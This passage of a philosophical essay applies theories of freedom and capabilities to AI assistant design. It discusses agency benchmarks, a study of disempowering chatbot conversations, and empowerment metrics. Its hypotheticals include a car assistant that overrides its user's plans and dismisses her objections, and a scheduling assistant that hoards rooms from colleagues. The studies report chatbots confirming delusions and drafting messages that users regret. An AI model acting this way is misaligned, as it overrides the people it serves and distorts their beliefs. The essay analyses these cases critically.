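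Suppose the smoker's car has an assistant that promotes self-mastery. One calm evening she asks it not to take her to the tobacconist, an instruction she can cancel whenever she likes. Frankfurt's account explains why this restriction, which she chose, may make her freer. Later the assistant infers that she would also be better off with fewer late nights and fewer visits to a former boyfriend, and it starts driving her home early. When she objects, it treats the objection as the sort of impulse she wanted help with, so nothing she says could count as evidence that the assistant is wrong. If its maker records these journeys as goals achieved, the company has reached Berlin's fifth step.

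As safeguards, the assistant should normally stop if she refuses at the time, unless she has knowingly arranged otherwise, and any override should be recorded as one.

Berlin admits that people can abuse the negative concept of freedom in the same way, by redefining the self that others should leave alone. An assistant that maximises options can also override people. For example, it might lock a climber in a hut to protect her future options, though it wouldn't have to claim that she wanted to be locked in.

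### Can we judge how a desire was formed?

Christman tries to keep self-government without the higher self. His only test is whether a person knew of reasonable alternatives, could have taken them and weighed them rationally. This blocks Berlin's argument at the third step, because the content of a desire never makes it higher. It also means that forcing someone to behave in a certain way can never make her freer.

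Christman's test distinguishes Karl from Ines, although they have the same job and had the same offers. Under this test, Karl could have become a teacher freely if he had reached the decision differently.

The test is neutral about what people want, but somebody has to decide which alternatives are reasonable and what counts as weighing them rationally. An assistant that treats leaving one's village as a reasonable alternative, and counts only a long list of pros and cons as weighing, would find that many people fail the test.

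On relational accounts of autonomy, many of them by feminist philosophers, people become able to govern themselves through their relationships with others, which can also damage this ability. Since nobody forms desires alone, the challenge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to show how a society can shape people's values without imposing them oppressively, whether through coercion, stigma or penalties for departing from accepted norms. Devi may have thought carefully about nursing, but if every woman who enrolled became the subject of gossip, she did so under pressure. This pressure can promote an ideal of how women should be, even if nobody intended it to. An assistant that a million people use could have a similar effect if it consistently treated one way of life as normal.

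Even if Christman is right that coercion never makes people freer in his sense, self-government can conflict with negative liberty. A government could fund public education or subsidise unusual ways of life so that people have real alternatives to consider. Some liberals object that respecting people means taking their choices at face value, so they deliberately don't inquire into the thinking behind those choices. Many make an exception for children, whose education should teach them to think for themselves, though others reply that parents' freedom includes deciding how to educate their children.

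An assistant faces this conflict in ordinary conversations. To find out whether Karl's wish to teach passes the test, it would have to ask who influenced him and what he was afraid of, and perhaps doubt his answers. A close friend might do this, but few people would want it from software they had asked to fill in an application form, especially if a company kept the transcript.

Christman's test is much easier to apply to the assistant's own influence. The assistant's developers can check whether it left out alternatives, concealed the commission or kept appealing to Karl's shame without knowing about his childhood. This check would have protected Karl without intruding on him, but it wouldn't help Devi, whose desires changed long before she met the assistant.

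### Testing how assistants behave

Researchers have started to test assistants for this kind of influence. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. It tests six behaviours that the researchers think support this capacity. For each behaviour, a language model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users and rated their quality, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. They sent these to 25 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's o3 then marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list.

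| Behaviour | The imaginary user | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | has an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | sends a passage containing one false claim | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | asks the model to make a major life decision, and says they will act on the answer | 39% |
| Encourage learning | asks for guidance on a problem without being told the answer | 34% |
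| Maintain social boundaries | asks the model to be, for example, a partner or financial adviser | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | leaves out crucial information | 24% |

In one test, a student asks why a statistic called adjusted R-squared falls as she adds variables to her analysis, and asks the model not to explain it directly. One model asked her what the statistic was designed to penalise, suggested an experiment with random variables, and scored 10. Another explained the answer directly and lost more points than it had, so it scored 0.

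No developer did best on everything. Anthropic's models averaged 60 per cent on deferring important decisions, and xAI's averaged 18 per cent. But Anthropic's did worst on avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25 per cent to Meta's 56. Newer models were not reliably better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. But several models from 2025 asked clarifying questions far more often than most earlier ones.

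When 468 people rated a sample of 900 replies, o3, the model that marked the replies, agreed moderately with their average rating. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual people agreed less with the average of the other raters, scoring 0.32. This supports using a model as the marker, but it also suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what supporting someone's agency looks like.

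The tests are also artificial, since each is a single English message written by a language model. A user's love of palindromes is a convenient test of whether a model respects the user's values, because it harms nobody, but the result may not predict how the model would respond to Karl's shame or Devi's village. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the scores as a target.

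### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users instead. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

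This is close to an exercise concept of freedom, and it can give the opposite result to empowerment. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values within it is empowered in this sense, even though he can bring about very little. Sharma and colleagues also describe someone who values a forest and asks an AI to write a public comment about plans to clear it. If the comment misrepresents her position, she is disempowered, even though she could have written the comment herself.

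Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, the researchers mostly measured *potential* disempowerment. In 0.076 per cent of conversations, the AI could severely distort someone's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. That would still be about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. Severe delegation of moral judgements or personal decisions was rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

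Some conversations contained evidence of harm. Users sent romantic messages that the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Frankfurt's addict says almost the same about the force that moves him. The researchers found signs of actions like these in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval than average. Sharma and colleagues think short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, but also that many people may really want to defer. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they don't record whether users would endorse that wish on reflection. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who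 depend on chatbots, some participants thought that delegating decisions helped them choose well, while one felt a need to talk to a chatbot before deciding anything.

The rates are rough estimates. The classifier was usually within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale, so it could often have confused mild cases with moderate ones. The researchers also examined each conversation separately and studied only one company's product. They think they undercounted actual harm, because people who regret a message may never return to the chatbot to mention it.

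### Which decisions should people make themselves?

Both studies would probably flag Karl's conversations, which none of the three measures in the table distinguishes from Ines's deliberation. The studies examine what an assistant says to people and who settles the question, but they don't record how many options people have. An assistant could correct every false belief Devi held and ask her excellent questions, and she could still have no course to apply for.

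The two studies also disagree about delegation. In HumanAgencyBench, a model loses points if it makes an important decision for someone who asks it to. The typical reply hesitated and then made a recommendation, as many people would expect a good adviser to do. Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as a problem in itself, because people may hand over a decision in a way that fits their values. If Lena decides, after careful thought, to let a chatbot choose among four jobs she likes equally, Frankfurt's account gives no reason to stop her. An assistant that refused for the sake of her agency would be putting its developers' view of self-government ahead of hers, a mild version of what worried Berlin.

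Developers therefore have to decide which choices are important enough to hand back to users, and when a user's unusual values deserve respect. Sturgeon and colleagues say that their criteria are not objective. They give the example of an assistant agreeing to be a user's companion, a response they mark down but others may consider appropriate.

Looking for regret works only when people eventually notice that something went wrong, though it seems to avoid some of these judgements because the user decides whether something did. Most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and conversations like theirs had above-average ratings. Karl, who likes his job and is grateful to his assistant, would show no regret either. To find him, someone would have to read what the assistant told him and judge whether it was persuasion or manipulation.

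## Should an AI follow a list of central capabilities or keep every option open?

Karl's assistant spent a month shaming him out of his other ambitions, but he kept all four of his job offers, so no measure of his options changed. A list of important freedoms could cover this kind of effect. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes practical reason, which means being able to form a view of what is good and to think critically about planning one's life. Karl arguably ended the month with less of it. A developer could give an assistant a list like this to work from instead of a number to maximise.

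### Ten capabilities, each with a floor

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and answers with ten things that people must be able to do or be:

| Capability | Roughly, being able to |
|---|---|
| Life | live a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | have good health, food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | move freely, be safe from assault, make choices about sex and reproduction |
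| Senses, imagination and thought | use one's mind, with an adequate education that includes literacy, and express oneself freely |
| Emotions | love, grieve and feel gratitude, without constant fear |
| Practical reason | form a view of the good and plan one's life |
| Affiliation | live with others and have their respect as an equal |
| Other species | live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
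| Play | laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms |

Nussbaum uses dignity to judge which human capacities belong on her list, because not all of them are worth developing. Children are born with a capacity for cruelty, but a child who never develops it has lost nothing. A child who never learns to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head has not lost much. Nussbaum admits that dignity is vague, but she thinks it leads to different policies from a concern with satisfaction. A child with Down syndrome might be content without schooling, but we would still fail to respect her dignity if we left her mind undeveloped.

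Each capability has a threshold, and a just society brings every citizen above all ten. A large amount of one does not make up for a shortage of another, and neither does money. If a government violates someone's constitutional right to practise her religion, she has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure. Empowerment has no such rule. It counts every outcome in the same total, so enough new outcomes of one kind will offset the loss of any other.

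Popular demand doesn't determine which capabilities belong on the list. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, points out that motorcyclists might pay a lot for the right to ride without a helmet, while some citizens would vote only if paid. She still considers the right to vote a basic entitlement and the right to ride without a helmet trivial.

Nussbaum's thresholds apply to what people can do, not what they actually do. She allows a few exceptions, including compulsory schooling for children and respectful treatment by the government. If a government gave every citizen a penny, offered to sell respectful treatment for a penny, and humiliated anyone who kept the money, citizens would have a choice. Nussbaum thinks nobody should have that choice, because governments must respect everyone.

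Nussbaum's account gives less help when two thresholds conflict. Poor parents may keep a child out of school because the family needs the child's wages to survive. Nussbaum accepts that a government may have to set temporary priorities, but she insists that it wrongs people whenever it neglects one capability to promote the others. A government that followed her would therefore know it was failing this family, but not which shortfall to remedy first.

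### Why Sen refuses to fix a list

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, accepts lists of capabilities but objects to a "fixed and final" one. People assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or setting out human rights, and he thinks each purpose needs its own selection and weights. These have to come from public discussion and should change as people learn more.

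The disagreement between Nussbaum and Sen over a list of central capabilities is narrower than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that some philosophers treat Nussbaum's list as definitive, but she describes it as open to revision and has revised it. She also agrees that people who only want to compare countries can pick whatever capabilities interest them. The remaining dispute is whether a philosopher should tell a nation that it has left out something essential. According to Nussbaum, Sen fears that endorsing a set of entitlements in international debate inhibits democracy. She replies that if a country denies girls an education, the argument against doing so can be sound long before most people there accept it.

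She also objects to Sen's treatment of freedom as a general good. When she pressed him in public, he answered that freedom is good in itself but people can use it badly, as some men use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. It seems absurd to call that freedom good in itself and bad only when misused.

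Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities, but he has a partial defence, since he expects public discussion to sort important freedoms from trivial and harmful ones. A goal-agnostic assistant also has no fixed list, but it lacks this defence because it leaves out the public discussion.

The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns proposed a procedure in 2003 for people who need a list but accept Sen's reasons against a permanent one. Whoever draws up the list should state and defend it openly, explain the method that produced it, and make it as general or detailed as its purpose requires. In practical work, they should write an ideal list first and then a feasible one, so that readers can see what they dropped for lack of data or money. The list should cover everything important, and no item should reduce to another.

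Notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* object that Robeyns ends up doing much the same as Nussbaum, because both propose a list to highly educated audiences and amend it in response to criticism, and neither would put it to a vote. This is probably true of how they work. But Robeyns's procedure would still constrain a company that builds AI assistants, because the company would have to publish its ideal list alongside the one it actually used.

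### What AI researchers do with lists

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves argue that an AI tool is ethically questionable when it damages one of the central capabilities on Nussbaum's list, and that auditors should look for the conversion factors its developers took for granted. They discuss an algorithm that American hospitals used to predict health risks. It treated past spending on health care as a sign of illness, but spending reflects illness only among people who have access to care, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

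Their audit has four steps. Developers document how they built the tool. Software then searches the documents for passages that rely on assumptions about users' circumstances. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages, then discuss changes with the developers. For example, if a company uses AI to choose which diabetic patients will receive prepared meals, an auditor might notice that the developers assumed everyone has a freezer and a microwave.

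In this design, the list helps people decide which harms to look for, and people make all the difficult judgements. Ratti and Graves illustrate the method with only one capability, health. They also say that Nussbaum's thresholds are unclear, which is a bigger problem for a machine that has to act on them than for an auditor who can raise a concern.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They name several parts of a flourishing life, including health, meaning, character and close relationships. They also sort theories of the good life into four families, which identify it with pleasure, getting what one wants, a list of objective goods, or the exercise of human excellences. They decline to choose between the four and warn that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life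 will become paternalistic. To prevent this, they propose relying on consent, with users and communities deciding what a system should promote.

The proposal names the goods but gives them no thresholds or weights, so two assistants could both claim to follow it and make opposite choices for the same person.

Heitzig and Potham object that a list of central capabilities is hard to compile, citing Robeyns, and that a machine would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply one. To judge whether someone is above the threshold for affiliation, for example, it would have to recognise humiliation.

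Heitzig and Potham themselves say that systems based on language models already understand social norms, which weakens the point about meaning. A system that understands norms well enough to predict how people will behave can probably tell whether somebody is able to read. Some items on the list, like humiliation, are much harder to judge, but a designer could start with the easy ones. The more serious difficulty is deciding who has the authority to compile the list.

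### Eight pastimes or reading

Suppose Olga lost the ability to read after a stroke. On a free afternoon she can do any one of four things, none of which involves reading. An assistant can pay either for a leisure pass, which would add eight activities such as bowling and pottery, or for therapy that is certain to restore her reading.

If the assistant counts the ways she could spend an afternoon, the pass raises her options from four to twelve, or from 2 bits to 3.58. The assistant buys the pass if its model treats reading as one activity, because the therapy then gives her five options, or 2.32 bits. It buys the therapy if its model treats each of the twenty novels on her shelf as a separate activity, because the therapy then gives her 24 options, or 4.58 bits.

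An assistant that follows Nussbaum checks each capability against its threshold. Literacy is part of senses, imagination and thought, so Olga is below the threshold for that capability. Her four pastimes put her above the threshold for play. Only the therapy removes a shortfall, so the assistant would choose it even if the pass offered eight hundred activities.

Now suppose that the people of Olga's town discuss how much reading matters compared with recreation. They score each from 0 to 1 and agree that the pass would raise her recreation score from 0.5 to 1, and the therapy would raise her reading score from 0 to 0.8. If $w$ is the weight on reading and $1-w$ the weight on recreation, the therapy is better when

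$$0.8\,w > 0.5\,(1 - w)$$

which is true whenever $w$ is above about 0.38. If everyone gives reading a weight between 0.5 and 0.8, they all choose the therapy. If a few people put it at 0.3, they would choose the pass, and the discussion has to continue.

| Method | Leisure pass | Reading therapy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, with reading as one activity | 3.58 bits | 2.32 bits | Pass |
| Count, with each novel separate | 3.58 bits | 4.58 bits | Therapy |
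| Thresholds | Still below one | Above all ten | Therapy |
| Public weights from 0.5 to 0.8 | Gains 0.10 to 0.25 | Gains 0.40 to 0.64 | Therapy |
| Public weights from 0.3 to 0.8 | Gains 0.10 to 0.35 | Gains 0.24 to 0.64 | No agreement |

A defender of open options can fairly object that counting afternoons is crude, because reading would also let Olga check her medicine, answer letters, fill in forms and travel alone. An assistant that had a detailed model and planned far ahead would count these too, and would very likely choose the therapy. But this depends on the designer having modelled these activities in at least as much detail as the bowling and the pottery.

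The thresholds help less if Olga also looks after a sick husband all day and has no leisure. Nussbaum defends including play on the list by describing women who come home from a job to do all the housework and care, so Olga would fall below that threshold too. The assistant would then have two shortfalls to address and no rule for ranking them. It would also have to notice that eight new pastimes are useless to someone with no free time, and that a carer for her husband would help her more than the pass.

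None of these methods involves asking Olga what she wants. She may prefer the pass because she has started to enjoy audiobooks and misses company. Nussbaum's approach would leave her free not to use the therapy, but that freedom would not get her the leisure pass. Nussbaum wrote her list for governments, and it makes sense for Olga to stay entitled to therapy from a public health service whether or not she wants it this year. It makes much less sense for an assistant that is spending Olga's own money to overrule her because literacy is on a list.

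### Whose values are on the list?

The usual objection to Nussbaum's list is that it imposes the values of one culture on everyone else. She answers that the list is abstract on purpose, so that each society can work out the details through its citizens, legislatures and courts. For example, Germany's restrictions on speech may suit its history but would be too strict for the United States. She also says that people of different religions can accept the list for political purposes without agreeing on the meaning of life.

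The freedom to leave a capability unused matters more in this argument than it did for Olga. Nussbaum gives the example of the Amish, who believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. Compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, while a right to vote does not. Even where a state rejects the list, she would normally use persuasion, reserving military and economic sanctions for crimes against humanity.

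These are good answers for governments, but they work poorly for an assistant that people use in a hundred countries. A company has no legislature to decide what counts as an adequate education in each country, so in practice the answer would come from its own staff and training data. Laukkonen and colleagues report that language models have far more similar values than people do, and warn against data that reflects the median AI researcher in San Francisco. Even if the list were abstract enough for every culture, the assistant would still apply one interpretation of it everywhere.

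The company could take its thresholds from local law instead, such as the end of compulsory schooling for education. But in a country that keeps girls out of school, the assistant would regard an uneducated girl as having enough education, which is the result Nussbaum wanted a list to prevent. Neither source is safe by itself. If the company published its thresholds, people in each country could at least see them and object.

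### Is it neutral to have no list?

Heitzig and Potham's approach seems to avoid this problem because it does not rank people's goals. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that we can rewrite the individual power metric in a way that exposes an assumption. If there are $N$ possible goals, then

$$I = \log_2 N + \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g C^g(s)^{\zeta}\right)$$

The part in brackets is an average over goals, each with a weight of $1/N$. They interpret it as the probability that the person succeeds, if each goal is equally likely to be hers and $C^\zeta$ is her chance of achieving that goal. Using the metric is therefore like starting from the belief that Olga is equally likely to want each goal on the list.

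As with the red car and the blue car, the weights depend on how the designer divides up the goals. If the goals are her four current pastimes, the eight new ones and reading, then reading has a weight of 1/13, or 8 per cent. If each of the twenty novels is a separate goal, reading has a weight of 20/32, or 63 per cent, though nobody decided that it deserved either weight.

Making every state of the world its own goal has the same fault, and Heitzig and Potham prefer goals that group many states together, such as all states in which Olga has read her post. But whoever decides which states belong together needs a view about which differences matter to people.

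Nussbaum says that other approaches always take some stand on questions of value, though often without stating or arguing for it. This is a fair criticism of a goal-agnostic assistant. People can quickly read a list of ten capabilities and argue about whether play belongs on it, but very few could inspect a model with millions of states and discover that it undervalues literacy. Heitzig and Potham do state their axioms openly, and developers could also publish the set of goals, although a long one would be hard to check.

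One advantage of a wide set of goals over a short list is that it may protect freedoms nobody has yet recognised as important. Nussbaum notes that for centuries people did not understand that a woman's right to refuse sex with her husband was crucial to her bodily integrity. An assistant following a list from that time would have given this freedom no weight, while one with a broad set of goals would probably have given it some, though perhaps no more than it gave to the freedom to choose a hobby.

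### A floor first, then open options

This suggests combining the two, as London and Heidari do when they set a minimum for everyone and leave people to pursue their own plans above it. An assistant could first bring a person up to the thresholds and then increase her individual power. It would pay for Olga's therapy first and her leisure pass later. The thresholds would stop many minor options from outweighing literacy, and the second step would give some weight to whatever the list left out.

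To build this, a designer would need to measure how far a person is below each threshold:

$$d_i = \max(0,\ \theta_i - r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is her level in capability $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the minimum. The simplest assistant would add up the shortfalls, minimize the total, and use individual power only to break ties. But a large improvement in health could then offset a small decline in education even when the person is below both minimums, which conflicts with Nussbaum's rule. If the assistant doesn't add up the shortfalls, it will sometimes have no answer, as when Olga lacked both reading and leisure.

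Giving the thresholds absolute priority has another drawback. If Olga's stroke did so much damage that therapy brings only tiny improvements, the assistant would keep buying therapy and never buy the pass. London and Heidari would allow her a lower minimum, but Nussbaum wants the same threshold for everyone, with extra help for those who need it, including a surrogate who acts for a person with a severe cognitive disability. For Olga, a device that reads print aloud might be enough, and it would leave money for pottery. But whether listening to a letter counts as reading it depends on what literacy is for, which the formula doesn't specify.

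A designer could also combine the two in the opposite way. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could pursue some other objective on condition that human power never falls below its starting level. They add that this condition may be impossible to meet. Olga's power, for example, will decline as she ages whatever the assistant does. The designer could instead compare her power with what it would have been without the assistant. But the condition would still apply only to her total power, so an assistant could meet it by adding pastimes while leaving her unable to read.

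Thresholds can also serve only as limits, so that the assistant must not push anyone below a threshold but has no duty to lift anyone above it. This version is much less likely to impose a way of life on people, though it would still rule out some kinds of help. Nussbaum observes that people can lose an ability when they have no opportunity to use it, so an assistant that dealt with all of Olga's letters while she was relearning to read might break the rule. But the rule would give the assistant no reason to offer her therapy.

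The better design probably combines a strict limit on doing harm with a duty to *offer* help to anyone below a threshold. The assistant would tell Olga about the therapy and the pass, say why it recommends the therapy, and buy whichever she chose. If she were too ill to answer and the decision could not wait, it would buy the therapy. The list matters most in that case, because the assistant has no wishes of hers to follow and counting options could favor either purchase.

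## How should freedom be shared when one person's options limit another's?

If Olga's assistant books the last therapy place at a clinic, another stroke patient, Ravi, has to wait until spring. A measure of Olga's freedom includes what she gained but not what he lost. Many of the options people value most depend on things two people can't have at once, such as a job, a house or an hour of a doctor's time, so an assistant that secures one for its user keeps it from somebody else.

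### Is there a fixed amount of freedom?

Hillel Steiner thinks all freedom is like this. In his *Essay on Rights* (1994) he defends a Law of Conservation of Liberty, which says that liberty can pass from one person to another but the total never grows or shrinks. *Escape from Leviathan and the Nature of Liberty* (2006), a blog post on libertarian theories of freedom, summarises the reasoning:

1. I am free to do something only if I control the physical things it requires, or would control them if I tried.
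2. If I control them, nobody else does.
3. So other people's freedom to do certain things implies that I am unfree to do them.

*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a review of the book, illustrates the law with home brewing. Suppose we all become free to brew beer at home. Each time I put a bottle in my refrigerator, I become free to take it out, and my neighbour becomes unfree to take it. Steiner confirmed to the reviewer that, on his view, new options always bring a matching increase in "unoptions".

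The reviewer disputes the second step. Steiner's example is the 1990 Wimbledon championship, which Boris Becker and John McEnroe were both free to enter but could not both have been free to win. The reviewer replies that each was surely free to concede a match between them, since neither was stopping the other, even though they couldn't both concede. In the same way, I can be free to take an empty seat on a bus simply because nobody else is going to sit there.

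This seems right, and empowerment is not conserved either. Suppose two people who cannot climb stairs work in a building with four floors. A new lift lets each of them reach any floor, so each goes from 0 bits of empowerment to 2. Steiner could reply that while one of them is sending the lift to the top, the other is unfree to send it to the bottom. But they care about getting to the right floor this morning, and both can if they wait a little. Steiner would also say that the stairs never made them unfree, because no other person was preventing them from climbing. His law depends on counting only what people prevent, and on counting each exact act separately.

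The law does appeal to him in one way. If the total amount of liberty cannot change, nobody can justify invading one person's liberty by claiming to increase the total.

### What does a total leave out?

People who think the total amount of freedom can grow need another argument against that justification. In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, Matt Zwolinski uses the abolition of slavery in the United States to show how hard it is to add freedom up. Abolition greatly increased the slaves' freedom but reduced that of their owners, who could no longer beat people or force them to work without legal interference. Zwolinski thinks justice required this loss, but anyone who wants to maximise freedom still has to subtract it.

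Measuring freedom in bits makes the problem worse. Suppose an owner decides each morning which of ten slaves will work in the field and which in the mill. He can choose among $2^{10}$, or 1,024, arrangements, which gives him 10 bits of empowerment. The slaves have none, because they have no control over where they work. After abolition, each of the ten decides for herself and has 1 bit, while the former owner has none. The total is 10 bits in both cases, so an assistant that maximised total empowerment would rank them equally.

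John Rawls's first principle of justice, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have together. This rules out a liberty to own other people, since not everyone could have it. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1973 that "most extensive" often doesn't determine which equal system to choose. Rawls had used the example of a debate, in which rules of order stop people from speaking whenever they like. Hart replied that these rules don't give the speakers more liberty, and that people accept them because they value being heard more than being able to interrupt.

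Hart also pointed out that giving everyone a liberty exposes each person to other people's use of it. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) gives an example, although it is not discussing Hart. A man walks in a forest every weekend to recover from work. Then a new law allows his neighbours to hunt there. He is still allowed to walk, but he may not dare to go. Even if the law lets him hunt too, whether he is better off depends on whether he would rather hunt or walk, so we can't tell by counting his liberties.

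Rawls later replaced "most extensive" with "fully adequate", which makes his principle closer to Raz's adequate range of options than to a maximum. An assistant told to give everyone the greatest equal freedom would face Hart's question whenever two liberties conflicted.

### Ten people and one key

Equal freedom can also be misleading when each person has it only because the others don't use theirs. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*, an essay from the 1980s, Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one heavy key on the floor. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then shut for good on the other nine. Nobody tries. Cohen says that each person is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but the ten suffer from *collective* unfreedom because they cannot all leave.

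Cohen was writing about workers under capitalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a worker may be able to escape by setting up a business through hard work and luck, but there is room for only a few to do so.

How much freedom the people in the room have depends on what we assume about the other nine:

| What we measure | With one key | If the door stayed open |
|---|---|---|
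| Empowerment of each person, if the others stay put | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment of all ten acting together | 3.46 bits | 10 bits |
| Individual power of each, if the others may want to leave | 0.06 bits | 1 bit |

The measure in the first row does not detect the problem. In the second row, the group can bring about only eleven results, because either nobody leaves or one of the ten does. The third row uses Heitzig and Potham's individual power metric, which averages over the goals other people might have. If each of the others is equally likely to want to leave or to stay, and the key goes at random to someone who wants it, a person who wanted to leave would succeed just under 20 per cent of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, her power is $\log_2(1 + 0.2^2)$, or about 0.06 bits.

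Cohen might think this estimate too pessimistic. If the others want to stay, she can walk out, just as I can take the empty seat on the bus. But the estimate is safer for an assistant that advises many people, because an assistant that treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed could tell a thousand applicants that the same job is within reach. Heitzig and Potham also mention that one could define the power of groups and base the measure for a population on that. This would detect Cohen's problem directly, but the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of people.

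Collective unfreedom is not always bad. In Cohen's example, a hotel with a hundred guests offers a trip on a coach with forty seats. The guests can't all go, but that doesn't matter if only thirty want to. Collective unfreedom matters in the locked room because people have good reason to want to leave.

### Rights or shares?

One way to settle conflicts is to give people rights, which limit what others may do to them even when breaking those limits would increase total freedom. Zwolinski thinks this is the proper libertarian view. He says that a person's liberty is a nearly inviolable constraint on how others may pursue their goals, and that a policy of maximising freedom could violate a few people's liberty if enough others gained.

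Steiner's rights work like right of way at a crossroads, which determines who goes first but not whose journey is more important. He requires that rights can never conflict. A florist who promises to deliver flowers to a wedding and to return a van at the same hour can't honour both people's rights. Steiner avoids such conflicts by treating all rights as property rights in particular things at particular times. The reviewer doubts that rights need to be free of conflict from the start, because courts can refine them when real conflicts occur.

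Under either version, an assistant must not cancel Ravi's booking, however much Olga would gain. But neither version does much to settle who gets an unbooked place. Steiner distinguishes "vested" liberties, which other people have a duty not to interfere with, from "naked" ones. My liberty to use a public telephone is naked because, although you may not push me away from it, you may stop me from using it by getting there first. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Nobody has a right to those rooms until they book them, so the assistant violates no rights, but the manager's colleagues can no longer find anywhere to meet.

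Van Parijs combines rights with a rule for sharing. People must have secure rights and own themselves, and within those limits a free society gives everyone the greatest possible real freedom by *leximin*. This rule first makes the smallest share as large as possible. If two arrangements tie, it compares the second smallest share, and so on. Suppose three people can have these amounts of real freedom, on some agreed scale:

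| Arrangement | Least free | Next | Most free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 18.9 |

Under leximin, B ranks first. C ranks below B because the least free person would have slightly less, and A ranks below B because the next least free person would have less. Ranking the options by the sum of the shares would put C first.

Leximin protects people from being sacrificed for a larger total, but C is hard to dismiss because a small loss to one person brings an enormous gain for the other two. Leximin also requires comparing how free people are, which rights avoid. To decide whether Olga or Ravi gets the last place at the clinic, we would have to know which of them is less free, while a queue only requires knowing who came first.

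### Why is a game harder to rank than a menu?

Some measures of freedom are based on a person's opportunity set, the options she can choose from. But when other people are also choosing, what she can have depends on their choices. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, credits Pattanaik with showing in 1994 that such measures fail for this reason, even for a simple economy in which people exchange goods.

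Bervoets examines two rules. The Max rule ranks a situation by the best result the person could get, given everything others might do. Under this rule, the walker loses nothing when hunting becomes legal, since he could still have a quiet walk if nobody came to hunt. The MaxMin rule ranks a situation by the best result the person can guarantee. The walker used to be able to guarantee a safe walk, and now he can guarantee only a weekend at home, so by this rule his freedom has fallen. The rules also disagree when others gain a helpful option. If doctors become free to practise modern medicine, a patient's best possible result improves, but the result the patient can guarantee may not, because a doctor might still refuse to use it.

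Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom takes into account how people actually behave. His example is a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A Black passenger told to give up her seat could comply or refuse, so Rosa Parks had two options. But refusing usually led to arrest and losing one's job, and only a handful of women did it. He measures freedom as the mutual information between each player's strategies and her own outcomes. This is close to effective empowerment, although he derived it from axioms about how a policy maker should rank institutions.

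This captures the pressure on the passengers, since hardly any of them refused. But it would also give a low score to people who all did the same thing out of conviction. Rommeswinkel also adds up all the players' scores, so a driver's control could make up for a passenger's lack of it unless the policy maker's separate valuation of the outcomes prevented this.

### An assistant, its user and a bystander

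Claire Yang and colleagues have tested what an assistant that serves one person does to someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, they train an assistant to raise the effective empowerment of its user, and then measure what happened to a bystander who was never part of its objective. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over the course of an episode with later steps counting for less, when the assistant behaves according to policy $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

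$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0$$

where $\pi_A$ is the behaviour that the assistant learned and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference for comparison. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random.

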